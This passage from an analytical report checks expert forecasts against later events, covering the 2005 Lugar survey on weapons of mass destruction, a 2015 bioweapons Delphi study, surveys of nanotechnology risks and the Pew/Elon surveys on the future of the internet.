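Lugar also asked how many countries without "a working nuclear weapon" would acquire one. These answers are easier to check than those about attacks, because a country that builds a bomb usually tests it.

| Period | Experts' mean | Experts' median | New nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 years | 4.0 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 years | 7.5 | 6 | 1 |

The one new state is North Korea, which first tested a bomb in October 2006. But North Korea had announced in February 2005, around the time the experts were answering, that it had nuclear weapons. If the announcement was true, the correct count of new states may be zero.

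If North Korea counts as a new nuclear state, the five-year forecast was good, since 65 of the 83 experts who answered expected one or two such states. The longer forecasts were much too high. Only eight of 77 experts expected fewer than two new nuclear states in ten years. Only three of 63 expected fewer than two in twenty years, so at least 60 were wrong.

This is stronger evidence of overestimation than the absence of attacks. If countries acquired bombs independently and at a steady rate, the chance that at most one would do so is about 9% for an average of 4.0 and about 0.5% for an average of 7.5.

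However, countries' decisions about nuclear weapons depend on one another. One respondent thought that Iran's programme would speed up similar efforts in Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia and Algeria. Another expected that if Iran got the bomb, the system for preventing proliferation would almost certainly collapse. Iran still had no bomb when the twenty years ended in 2025, so experts who reasoned this way may have made one large mistake about Iran rather than half a dozen separate ones.

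Precautions may also have helped. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that international inspectors later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015, and Western governments spent heavily on preventing terrorism. But Lugar's survey asked experts what would happen, so their answers should already have allowed for the precautions they expected. Precautions could excuse their forecasts only by working better than the experts expected. Nearly four-fifths of the experts thought their own governments were spending too little on preventing proliferation, so some may have underestimated how much governments would achieve. Some may also have stressed the danger because they wanted governments to spend more.

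### The reanalysis of 2024

Booker and colleagues found an unusual number of answers around 50%. Across the eight questions about attacks, 12.3% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with 4.5% in the band just below and 3.7% in the band just above. Lugar's charts don't separate answers of exactly 50%, but those probably account for most of the excess, because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

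Such answers make the means harder to interpret, but they account for little of the overestimate. If we count every answer in that band as 50% and remove them all, the four ten-year means fall by only about three or four percentage points each, and their Brier score improves from 0.11 to about 0.09.

The analysts also estimated 651 individual answers from the charts. The type of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation between answers. Differences between the experts presumably explain much of the rest. Lugar did not publish individual answers, even anonymously, so no one can tell whether physicists differed from diplomats or whether the same people were pessimistic throughout. Almost everyone answered almost every question, although Booker and colleagues doubt that anyone was an expert on all of them. Their recommendations include asking experts for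 ranges and reasons.

Booker and colleagues calculated how likely the absence of attacks would be at different levels of risk. If the chance of an attack in one period is p, the chance of none in n periods is (1 − p)ⁿ. Part of their table follows.

| Chance of an attack in each period | No attack in one period | No attack in two | No attack in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 15% | 85% | 72% | 52% |
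| 25% | 75% | 56% | 32% |
| 55% | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| 75% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts predicted poorly and that the vast majority should have given answers of no more than about 10%. The table supports a milder conclusion. Four five-year periods have passed since 2005, and twenty years without an attack would be surprising if the risk had been 55% in each period, but not if it had been 15%. The experts also gave five-year forecasts only for the first period, and may have expected the risk to change.

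The analysts also treated the five-year means as steady rates of attack and calculated, for each kind of attack, the chance that none would occur in fifteen years. The results ranged from 44% to 61%, which they called no better than flipping a coin. They make too much of this, because an outcome that a forecast gave about a 50% chance is little evidence against the forecast.

Their findings on how people used the survey are more damaging. They found 119 documents that cited it between 2005 and mid-2023, including academic articles, news stories and congressional hearings. They classed 105 of these as uncritical, which is slightly harsh because 15 of the 105 raised some doubts before using the figures. The other 90 raised none. Only 14 documents mentioned how widely the experts disagreed. One thesis called the survey perhaps "the most compelling case" for the probability of a dirty bomb attack.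 An online appendix from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes a local news site in Alaska, which said that the world "faces a 29 percent chance" of a nuclear attack within ten years. This statement leaves out Lugar's warning about his method and presents an average of widely scattered opinions as a fact.

In his summary, Lugar suggested that the combined risk of at least one attack with these weapons was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten, but he did not explain how he had reached those figures. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce them. Combining the medians as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, which is close, but Lugar's report says the risks cannot be combined this way.

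### Fifty-nine experts on biological attack

A decade after Lugar's survey, US officials were debating whether to fund gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. One fear was that terrorists or hostile states might misuse the results. Boddie, Watson and colleagues argued in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015) that judging this danger required first estimating how likely biological weapons were to threaten national security. They used a Delphi study, which was part of a project advising the US Department of Homeland Security on biological threats, according to the UPMC Center for Health Security's *Annual Report 2014-2015* (2015).

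The 59 participants included current and former officials, academics and people from industry, with backgrounds in biology, medicine, public health and national security. According to an Ars Technica story excerpted in the blog post *Risk* (2015), on average they put the chance of a large-scale biological weapons attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years at 57.5%. They still disagreed after seeing one another's views, with answers ranging from 1% to 100%.

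Participants with a background in biology gave lower estimates than the others, and baby boomers were more likely than younger participants to give high ones. Biologists may know more about how hard it is to grow and spread a dangerous microbe, while security specialists may know more about who wants to try. The average depended partly on whom the researchers invited, and a panel with more biologists would probably have produced a lower one.

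The ten years ended in 2025 with no publicly known attack of this kind. The CTC Sentinel (2022), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, described bioterrorism as rare and likely to remain so. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at "effectively zero". COVID-19 killed more than a million people in the United States during that decade, but there is no good evidence that anyone released the virus as a weapon.

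The average forecast therefore gets a Brier score of 0.575², or 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. The participant who said 1% scored almost perfectly, though perhaps only by luck.

The threshold of 100 people made this question more precise than Lugar's, but it is a low threshold. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill by putting salmonella in restaurant salad bars. Nobody died and the attack took little skill, yet it would probably have counted if "large-scale" meant only that at least 100 people were affected. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people, but "affecting" might also include the thousands more who took antibiotics as a precaution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which covers AI-assisted attacks, instead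 uses a threshold of more than 100,000 deaths.

Because the threshold was so low, the rise from 32.6% in Lugar's survey to 57.5% is also not evidence that experts had become more worried. Lugar had asked about attacks causing numerous deaths, and far more attacks could make 100 people ill than could kill that many. The low threshold also raises the base rate. If the Oregon attack was the only one that qualified in the four decades before 2015, the rate was about 25% per decade, and a forecast of 25% would have scored 0.06.

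An attack could also have made 100 people ill since 2015 without anyone recognising it, because a covert attack can pass for a natural outbreak. The participants thought a covert attack more likely than an open one by a state. In Oregon, health officials at first blamed the outbreak on restaurant workers' hygiene, and investigators took about a year to establish that the poisoning was deliberate.

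If there was no such attack, the two surveys together provide somewhat better evidence about biological forecasts than either alone, because they cover different decades. If the decades are independent, the experts' mean probabilities imply a 29% chance (0.674 × 0.425) of no attack in either. A forecaster who said 5% in 2005 and 25% in 2015, to allow for the later survey's lower threshold, would have put that chance at 71%, about two and a half times as high.

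## Nanotechnology: what scientists worried about in the 2000s

Lugar's experts gave percentages, but researchers who surveyed nanotechnology scientists in the 2000s didn't ask for probabilities or name a year. They asked which harms the technology might cause, or how serious its risks were. We can therefore compare the scientists' answers only loosely with almost twenty years of evidence.

Nanotechnology means making and using structures measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A human hair is very roughly 80,000 nanometres wide, and an engineered nanomaterial has at least one dimension below about 100 nanometres. Familiar substances can behave differently at that size, partly because a gram of tiny particles has far more surface than a gram of coarse powder. By 2007 shops were selling tennis rackets and golf clubs made with nanotechnology, and food containers with silver nanoparticles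 that kill bacteria.

Popular debate often focused instead on "grey goo", the idea that molecular machines able to copy themselves might run out of control and consume the living world. The engineer Eric Drexler warned of this in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Nobody had built such a machine when the surveys took place, and nobody has since.

The British government asked the country's two senior academies of science and engineering to examine the field. Their working group's report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (Royal Society, 2004), found no evidence that self-replicating machines would be possible in the foreseeable future. The group was more concerned about loose nanoparticles, which people can inhale, and asked for immediate research on their effects on health and the environment. It thought carbon nanotubes deserved special caution because some are long and thin like asbestos fibres.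 Until more was known, it advised factories and laboratories to treat both as if they were hazardous. Like the Asilomar organisers, the group gave reasons and precautions but no probabilities.

### Scientists and the public in 2007

Three years later, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues asked American nanotechnology researchers and the American public the same questions for *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007). They interviewed 1,015 adults by telephone and received postal questionnaires from 363 scientists and engineers. They found the scientists by searching more than 90,000 recent publications for US authors whose work others had cited at least five times. The response rate was about 40% among the scientists and about 31% among the public.

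Respondents said whether they agreed that nanotechnology may lead to each of seven harms. The public was more likely than the scientists to agree about five: loss of privacy "because of tiny new surveillance devices", loss of US jobs, use by terrorists, an arms race and self-replicating robots. The scientists were more likely to agree about pollution and "new human health problems". University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech’s health, environment impacts worry scientists* reports that 20% of scientists and 15% of the public agreed about pollution, while more than 30% of scientists and 20% of the public agreed about health problems. According to NNI's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), a summary from the US government's nanotechnology programme, the fewest people in both groups saw a risk from self-replicating robots, about one in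 twenty scientists and one in ten members of the public.

The result attracted attention because scientists had usually seen less risk than the public in nuclear power and genetically engineered food. The gap on health is too large to be explained by sampling error. The gap on pollution is less certain because it is only about twice its standard error. Even on health, most of the scientists did not agree that there was a risk.

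Scheufele summarised the scientists' position as "we don't know. The research hasn't been done," and did not present their answers as predictions. The scientists may also have been repeating points from a debate that most of the public had missed, since campaigners and official bodies had been calling for more safety research.

### How little "may" reveals

A scientist who puts the chance of new health problems at 5% can truthfully agree that nanotechnology may cause them. Manski's reasoning about yes-or-no answers works for any threshold for agreeing, not only 50%. If people agree whenever they put the probability above *t*, and a share *s* of them agree, the average probability across the whole group lies between *s* × *t* and *s* + (1 − *s*) × *t*.

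| Threshold for agreeing | Scientists' average (30% agree) | Public's average (20% agree) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% to 33.5% | 1% to 24% |
| 50% | 15% to 65% | 10% to 60% |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so the public could have thought health problems more likely than the scientists did even if both groups used the same threshold. The two groups may well have used different thresholds.

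### Which experts, and which country

Later surveys cast doubt on whether scientists in general worried more. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2010 survey of 404 American and Canadian experts, of whom 180 developed nanomaterials, 121 studied their safety and 103 worked for regulators or other government bodies. They rated 14 uses and situations from "almost no risk" to "high risk". The developers gave the lowest ratings and the government group the highest, with the widest gap on nanomaterials in the workplace. The average rating therefore depends on whom the researchers invite, as in the 2015 survey on biological weapons.

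The group an expert belonged to explained only about 4% of the variation in overall ratings. The best predictor was how risky the same person thought ten other technologies and products were, such as nuclear power, vaccines and pesticides. Adding those answers raised the explained share from 25% to 39%. The ratings therefore probably partly reflect a general attitude to risk rather than a judgement about nanotechnology. The order of the ratings is more promising, because all three groups ranked the 14 situations similarly, with nanomaterials in computer chips rated lowest. This agreement doesn't show that the order is correct, but later evidence could test it.

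An Australian study published in 2015, *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, found the reverse of the 2007 pattern. About 66% of the public saw a risk to health, compared with 27% of academics, 21% of government respondents and 5% of people in business.

### Nanotubes and cancer

The strongest evidence of a hazard concerns MWCNT-7, a stiff, needle-like, multi-walled carbon nanotube. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". IARC (2017) put all other carbon nanotubes in its "not classifiable" group because there was too little evidence either way.

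According to *Time-Course of Transcriptomic Change in the Lungs of F344 Rats*, the agency relied mainly on four animal experiments. In three of them, researchers injected nanotubes into the abdomen or scrotum of rats or mice, which then developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the body's linings best known for its link to asbestos. In the fourth, mice inhaled nanotubes after receiving another chemical that starts tumours. Workers are not exposed to nanotubes by injection, so the first three experiments show what nanotubes can do once they reach the tissue, but not how many would reach it.

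Later work has partly filled that gap. In a two-year test published in 2016, rats that inhaled MWCNT-7 developed lung cancer but not mesothelioma. In a 2026 study, *Dose–Response Relationships for Lung Tumor and Pleural Mesothelioma Induction*, rats developed both after researchers repeatedly put the tubes into their windpipes. Long-term inhalation studies of other nanotubes are still scarce.

European regulators have gone further than the cancer agency. Since 1 May 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2564* (2024) has required suppliers to label some multi-walled nanotubes as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled. The rule applies only to tubes at least 30 nanometres wide and at least 5 micrometres long. The cancer agency's advisers have recommended that it review multi-walled nanotubes again, but the meetings listed in its July newsletter, IARC (2026),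 run to October 2027 and cover other substances.

These classifications describe hazard, meaning the ability to cause harm at some dose. They do not estimate how many people have been exposed to such a dose, and neither is based on cancers found in people who worked with nanotubes.

### Silver and titanium dioxide

Silver particles provide the strongest support for the worry about pollution. Conservation scientists also picked nanosilver in a horizon scan of threats to wildlife. European rules give nanosilver the same human health warnings as solid silver, so they don't support the idea that it is especially dangerous to people, but they do treat it as far more toxic to life in water. When regulators assess a mixture, they use a multiplier to make very toxic ingredients count for more, and the multiplier is 1,000 for nanosilver but 10 for coarser silver powder. This multiplier reflects the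 potential for harm rather than harm that has occurred. Sewage works turn most silver particles into silver sulphide, which is much less toxic, and nobody has documented widespread damage to rivers or lakes from nanosilver.

It is harder to tell whether titanium dioxide has caused the harm scientists worried about. Manufacturers used it for decades to whiten sweets and sauces, and some of its particles are nano-sized. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority said it could no longer consider the additive safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The European Union banned it from food the following year. British and Canadian regulators reviewed much the same evidence and continued to allow it. Neither side had found anyone whom the additive had made ill.

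The European court rulings concern a different question, whether the powder causes cancer when inhaled. In 2019 the Commission adopted a rule classifying certain powders as suspected carcinogens, and manufacturers challenged it. The case depended on a study of rats whose lungs had filled with particles. If the dose overwhelmed the lungs, the tumours are little evidence about the substance itself. The EU's scientific committee had estimated how full the lungs were from the density of the particles, but particles form loose clumps, which take up more room than the particles alone.

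The EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022, and the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the annulment in August 2025. The higher court agreed that the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors, but said the General Court had gone too far by settling the scientific question of density itself (*The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium*, 2025). The judgment therefore doesn't show that the inhaled powder is safe, and it doesn't affect the food ban. The campaign group foodwatch blamed industry lobbying and accused companies of withholding information about the nano-sized forms (*EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*).

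### Illness in people

There is much less evidence of illness. In *Current state of knowledge on the health effects of engineered nanomaterials*, Schulte, Leso and colleagues reviewed 27 human studies from 2003 to 2018 and found limited evidence of harm in workers. Several studies found changes in blood or breath that suggest inflammation. A *Club Cells* review describes one such study, in which 124 workers at 14 Taiwanese plants showed changes in markers of lung damage within six months, compared with 77 unexposed people. Such changes may be, at most, early signs of disease.

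The most serious reported cases come from a Chinese print works, where seven women fell ill after working unprotected for 5 to 13 months with a coating that contained silica particles about 30 nanometres wide. They had scarred lungs with fluid around them, and doctors found the particles in their tissue. Schulte and colleagues say only that the particles may have contributed, and the women had also inhaled other fumes. The link is clearer for a man who died after spraying molten nickel, which produced nanoparticles, and for a chemist who became allergic after handling nickel nanopowder. Larger pieces of nickel are also toxic and cause allergies, so it is debatable whether these were new health problems.

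The best-known false alarm about nanotechnology came from consumers. In 2006 about a hundred Germans reported breathing trouble after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but German authorities later found that it contained no nanoparticles.

The number of harms also depends on how nanotechnology is defined. Carbon black, a soot-like powder used in tyres, has been sold for more than a century, and many of its particles are nano-sized. Workers who breathe a lot of it have weaker lungs. Counting carbon black as nanotechnology therefore adds a harm that is well documented but not new.

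### What the worry was worth as a forecast

| Harm in the 2007 surveys | Who agreed more often | Record to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New health problems | Scientists | Tumours in animals; a few illnesses in people, some disputed |
| More pollution | Scientists | Strong toxicity in water tests; no documented widespread damage |
| Loss of privacy through tiny devices | Public | Large losses of privacy, mostly through phones and websites |
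| Use by terrorists | Public | No known attack |
| Arms race | Public | Military research, but no generally recognised race |
| Loss of US jobs | Public | No large losses clearly traced to nanotechnology |
| Self-replicating robots | Public | Nobody has built them |

The survey answers included no probabilities or deadlines, so we can't calculate a Brier score or identify false alarms. The prediction "may lead to new human health problems" can't be proved false, however healthy people remain, though a single death from nickel particles might be enough to make it true.

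The scientists rated health as their highest concern and robots as their lowest. This order fits the laboratory evidence, as toxicologists have since found hazards in some particles. It is only modest evidence that the scientists could tell likely harms from unlikely ones, because the public also ranked robots last and the Royal Society's group had already pointed to inhaled particles.

The survey's wording covers both tests showing that some nanomaterial causes cancer in animals and nanotechnology making large numbers of people ill, so how well the scientists did compared with the public depends on which is meant. The scientists who agreed were right about the animal tests within a few years, but the less worried public was closer on widespread illness by 2026. The scientists' worry was a useful guide to what needed testing, though it remains unproven as a forecast of illness.

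### Why harm may have stayed hidden

Defenders of the warning reasonably reply that nobody should expect to see much illness yet. *Malignant peritoneal mesotheliomas of rats induced by multiwalled carbon nanotubes* reports a delay of up to 40 years between asbestos exposure and mesothelioma, so someone who first handled nanotubes in 2006 might not fall ill until the 2040s. Schulte and colleagues add that few people work with the newer materials, that exposures have generally been small, and that employers have tried to control them. If the controls worked, the warning partly prevented the harm it predicted. The print workers had no protection, which fits that explanation, but one disputed outbreak is weak evidence.

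Monitoring has also been weak. Most studies examined workers only once, and *Systematic Review of Screening and Surveillance Programs to Protect Workers from Nanomaterials* points to the lack of an agreed definition of exposure. The groups were small too. If researchers followed 124 workers and none developed a particular disease, they could rule out only a risk above about 2.4% (3/124) at the usual 95% confidence, so they could easily miss a disease that affected one worker in a hundred.

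The reply is strong for nanotubes. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that they cause cancer in workers and, if they do, a 5% chance that a case would have been recognised by now. Seeing no case should lower the first estimate only to 49%. The reply is weaker for titanium dioxide in food, because hundreds of millions of people have eaten it over several decades. A large effect would probably have shown up by now, but a small rise in a common illness such as bowel cancer could still have gone unnoticed.

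## The internet and social media: the Pew and Elon surveys

The researchers who surveyed nanotechnology scientists asked what "may" happen and named no year. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, and Elon University in North Carolina have put better-dated questions about the internet to experts since 2004. In their "Future of the Internet" surveys they ask what will be true by a stated year, and three of those years, 2014, 2020 and 2025, have now passed. (Their 2018 and 2021 surveys on artificial intelligence look ahead to 2030.)

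| When the survey ran | Respondents | Target year | Form of the main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2004 | 1,286 | 2014 | One prediction, to accept, reject or challenge |
| Winter 2005–06 | 742 | 2020 | One scenario, to accept or reject |
| Winter 2007–08 | About 1,196 | 2020 | One scenario, to accept or reject |
| Winter 2009–10 | 895 | 2020 | A choice between two opposite scenarios |
| Autumn 2011 | 1,021 | 2020 | A choice between two opposite scenarios |
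| Winter 2013–14 | 2,551 | 2025 | Yes-or-no and open questions |

The organisers started with people who had published predictions about the internet in the early 1990s and encouraged them to invite colleagues. They later recruited through mailing lists, Twitter and Facebook. For the last survey in the table, they invited more than 12,000 people, and about a fifth answered at least one question. A third of those who answered the main open question gave "other" as their main area of interest in the internet. In *What will digital life look like in 2025?*, Anderson (2014) calls that survey a "non-scientific, opt-in canvassing".

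The loose recruitment may have mattered less than the enthusiasm most respondents shared. In *The future of social relations*, Anderson and Rainie (2010) reported the answers of 371 longtime participants separately, and 85% of them thought the internet would be good for their relationships, the same share as in the whole group. Anderson and Rainie found this optimism unsurprising because technology experts tend to like the technology.

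### Several predictions in one

Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) say in *The Future of the Internet* that they wrote their predictions "to inspire reactions" and often combined several ideas in a single prediction. For example, they asked whether the internet would enlarge people's social networks and so increase trust in society. Many respondents agreed that networks would grow but doubted that this would increase trust.

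The percentages are hard to interpret when a scenario has several parts. If a scenario has four independent parts, each with a 70% chance of coming true, the chance that all four do is 0.7⁴, or 24%. A careful respondent should therefore reject the scenario despite thinking each part likely, but a less careful one might accept it because most of it sounds right.

From 2009 the organisers offered pairs of opposite scenarios, but sometimes neither scenario fitted. They warned respondents that some choices might be impossible, since they mainly wanted written comments. Anderson and Rainie also said that the surveys were not a forecast. Checking the percentages against events therefore uses them for a purpose that the organisers disclaimed, although the organisers later made such checks themselves.

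### The organisers' review of 2020

In *Predicting the Internet* (December 2020), Vogels, Rainie and Anderson looked back at eight topics from the four surveys about 2020. The table's last column applies the original wording more strictly than they did.

| Scenario for 2020 | Experts' answer | Organisers' verdict | On the exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet makes people smarter and improves their choices | 81% agreed (2009–10) | Evidence on both sides | No agreed measure |
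| Tolerance has advanced significantly, largely because of the internet | 56% disagreed (2007–08) | Doubts largely justified | Majority right |
| Western technology firms face penalties if they help authoritarian governments block or monitor protesters | 51% agreed (2011) | Neither scenario came true | Majority wrong |
| English is so indispensable online that it displaces some languages | 57% disagreed (2005–06) | Majority "somewhat accurate" | Majority probably right |
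| Virtual reality makes most people in advanced communities more productive but addicts many; augmented reality is popular | 56% (2005–06) and 55% (2007–08) agreed | Not yet | Majority wrong both times |
| Work and leisure merge, and workers benefit | 56% agreed (2007–08) | "Indisputably true" | Merging yes; benefit unchecked |
| Anyone anywhere can get mobile service at extremely low cost | 56% agreed (2005–06) | Wide coverage, uneven cost and use | Majority wrong |
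| Institutions are significantly more efficient and responsive | 72% agreed (2009–10) | Mixed | No agreed measure |

Vogels and colleagues do not explain why they picked these eight. The eight cover nine of the four surveys' 33 scenarios about 2020, because virtual and augmented reality were separate questions. Two of the three reviewers had run the surveys. The reviewers gathered statistics and research on each topic and interviewed nine past respondents, introducing several of them as people who had seen the future accurately. They set no rule for deciding whether a scenario had come true.

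Their main conclusion was that many forecasts were "on the mark". Judged by the scenarios' exact wording, the majority of respondents was right about only two topics. Both times it had rejected the scenario, which is the safer answer when scenarios are this elaborate.

The reviewers were especially generous in their verdict on work. The pandemic had just sent millions of people to work at home, so work and leisure had certainly merged. But the scenario also included the claims that workers had given up the old boundaries willingly and were better off, and the reviewers tested neither. On mobile service, they reported that 3G or faster networks covered 93% of the world's people. Yet 3.6 billion people did not use the internet in 2019, and a gigabyte of mobile data cost $75.20 on average in Zimbabwe, compared with $0.88 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

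The question about intelligence came from a magazine debate. In 2008 the writer Nicholas Carr argued in *The Atlantic* that easy searching was weakening people's concentration, and the futurist Jamais Cascio replied that the internet was sharpening other abilities. Respondents had to choose between a scenario that declared Carr wrong and one that declared him right. AoIR's *PIR Survey*, a mailing-list announcement from the time, gives the share who sided against Carr as 76% rather than 81%. The higher figure may be for the longtime participants alone.

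Carr told the reviewers that later research supported him, citing experiments in which the mere presence of a phone reduced people's working memory. A replication published in 2022 did not find that effect. Vogels and colleagues cite a 2019 research overview that contains support for both men, but nobody has shown that the internet made people more or less intelligent overall.

### What respondents admitted missing

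Cascio himself thought the debate had been about the wrong thing. He told the reviewers that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, which he now considered the main story of the 2010s. He and other futurists had thought of the internet as a way to get information, so they asked whether it would make people cleverer. It turned out to be mainly a way to interact, and very good at "manipulating emotion". He also regretted assuming that it was always good for marginalised groups to find one another, since some were marginal because they were dangerous.

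Other interviewees had predicted part of what happened. Christine Boese, a digital strategist, had predicted in 2007–08 that people with extreme views would find support online. She had not expected the resulting divisions to spread so far into offline life, and noted that feeds personalised by algorithms were not yet powerful when she answered. Susan Mernit, a former internet executive, said that the need for approval through "likes", starting at about age 12, had been "unimaginable in 2008".

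These recollections come from nine people the reviewers selected, so they do not show how many of the original respondents missed the same things. At least one respondent did think about emotion, predicting in Anderson and Rainie's 2010 report new syndromes that would be "variations of depression caused by the lack of meaningful quality relationships".

### Attacks on networks

The review covered almost no predictions of harm apart from addiction to virtual reality. The 2004 survey, which contained the organisers' most popular warning, fell outside the review's scope because its target year was 2014. In that survey, Fox and colleagues asked whether at least one "devastating attack" would hit the information network or the country's power grid within ten years. 66% of respondents agreed, 11% disagreed, 7% challenged the prediction and the rest did not answer.

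The survey did not define "devastating", and several respondents complained about this. The science writer Fred Hapgood thought the internet was too decentralised for an attack to shut it down for 24 hours. Simson Garfinkel, a computer security specialist, wrote that "roughly one devastating attack" already occurred every six to twelve months, so in his sense of the word the prediction was true before the survey began.

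On a stricter reading, the prediction was a false alarm. In 2007 attackers repeatedly knocked Estonian banks and government websites offline, and in 2012 other attackers wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a Californian substation in 2013, but the utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. None of these attacks disabled the internet or the American grid. The first blackout that investigators firmly attributed to hackers came in Ukraine in December 2015, more than a year after the deadline, and lasted a few hours. Better security may have prevented something worse, but nobody has a comparison that would show whether it did.

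The organisers asked a more precise question in 2013–14. According to Elon University's *Elon & Pew Research look at the chances of major cyber attacks*, they asked whether, by 2025, a large cyberattack would have done "widespread harm" to a country's security and its ability to protect itself and its people. "Widespread harm" meant significant loss of life, or losses "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". Sixty-one percent of the 1,642 respondents said yes and 39% said no.

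The closest candidate is NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion, the largest widely accepted estimate for a single attack. That is still short of "tens of billions", and much of the loss fell on companies outside Ukraine. In 2022, Russia disabled a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used, just as it invaded. That attack did affect a nation's capacity to defend itself, but it caused far less than tens of billions of dollars in damage.

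The attack probably did not happen, but this is open to dispute because indirect losses are hard to count. Two respondents had anticipated this problem. Bill Woodcock, who ran an internet infrastructure organisation, thought indirect losses might "easily top tens of billions" without much physical damage. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft expected that someone might exaggerate thefts to reach that figure.

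By Manski's reasoning about yes-or-no answers, the 61% is compatible with an average probability from about 31% to 81%. If no such attack occurred, the Brier score for that average could be anything from 0.09 (good) to 0.65 (very poor). Some answers also didn't match the reasons respondents gave. Justin Reich of Harvard said yes, but explained that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war and would similarly keep cyberattacks at a low level.

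Some of the written comments were more accurate than the vote. Joel Halpern, an engineer at Ericsson, thought that an accident was more likely than an attack to cause tens of billions of dollars in damage, and the forecaster Paul Saffo also worried more about error than malice. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. By one estimate, the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion directly, so this accident also fell short of the threshold, but it was among the most disruptive computer failures on record.

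### Runaway machines and violent refusers

*The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) reports two other warnings that the 2020 review left out. The first was that by 2020 automated systems would take over some key activities, such as surveillance and security, so completely that "technology beyond our control" would create dangers people would not recognise until they were irreversible. Of the respondents, 42% agreed and 54% disagreed.

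Automation caused serious harm in those years. In May 2010 automated trading helped wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes, although most of the loss was reversed the same day. In 2018 and 2019 flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. But regulators recognised both dangers and acted on them, the opposite of what the scenario described. So the majority looks right, though nobody could have proved it in 2020, because there is no evidence to check for a danger that people have not yet recognised.

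The second warning was that people left behind by technology would form a new cultural group of "refuseniks", some of whom would commit "acts of terror or violence in protest against technology". This time 58% agreed and 35% disagreed.

The respondents who agreed correctly predicted violence but were wrong about who would commit it. In 2011 a Mexican group opposed to nanotechnology sent a parcel bomb that injured two academics. In spring 2020 arsonists attacked dozens of British phone masts, many of them apparently in the belief that 5G signals spread or worsened COVID-19. The rumours about 5G had spread largely through social media, so the arsonists had hardly withdrawn from modern communications. No sizeable new culture of refusers appeared.

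They also deserve only modest credit for predicting the violence. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people in a campaign against modern technology between 1978 and 1995, so at least one more attack somewhere in the world within 14 years was likely.

### Friendships and young minds

In the 2009–10 survey, 85% of respondents expected to say in 2020 that the internet had been "mostly a positive force" on their friendships, marriage and other relationships, and 14% chose the negative version. The organisers did not ask the same people again in 2020, which would have been the only direct test of these predictions.

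Pew's polls of the public suggest the optimists were probably right about their own lives. In 2018, 88% of American internet users said the internet had mostly been good for them personally. But only 70% said it had been good for society, down from 76% four years earlier, and in 2020 nearly two-thirds of American adults thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country. A question about respondents' own relationships does not measure harm to other people, so the 85% is not evidence that respondents thought social media was safe.

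In 2011, the organisers asked how constant connection would affect the way young people think and learn by 2020. *Millennials will benefit and suffer due to their hyperconnected lives* (Anderson and Rainie, 2012) reports that 55% expected mostly good effects and 42% expected mostly bad ones. Many who chose the good outcome said this was more a hope than a best guess, and Anderson and Rainie thought the true division was closer to 50–50.

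Both scenarios assumed that young people's brains would be "wired" differently from those of people over 35, an assumption some respondents disputed. In the bad scenario, young people could not think deeply, lacked social skills and depended on their devices "in unhealthy ways". It is still unclear which scenario was closer to the truth. Average scores in the OECD's international school tests slipped a little between 2012 and 2018, but test scores cannot show whether phones were the cause. People who often use several media at once do worse on some tests of attention, but the differences are small and may exist because distractible people are more drawn to multitasking.

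### Jobs lost to AI and robots

Respondents split almost evenly on another question from 2013–14, whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025" (wording from Elon University's *Digital Life in 2025*, 2014).

Total employment shows no net loss. American employers had about 139 million people on their payrolls in mid-2014 and more than 155 million at the end of 2025, while unemployment fell from about 6% to under 5%. These totals alone can't rule out losses from automation, because growth in other industries could have offset them.

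Studies of particular technologies have found different effects on employment. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that between 1990 and 2007, industrial robots reduced employment in the American areas that adopted them most. Other researchers found that in Germany, new service jobs offset the factory jobs that robots replaced. In 2025, economists at Stanford reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to other workers. Researchers at Yale found no clear disruption to the labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT.

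The respondents who said no were probably right about 2025, since any net loss was too small to show in the national figures. This is still disputed because nobody can count the jobs that AI and robots created. If the organisers had asked respondents to predict the unemployment rate in December 2025, anyone could now check the answers, though those answers would reveal less about automation.

### Polarisation and extremism

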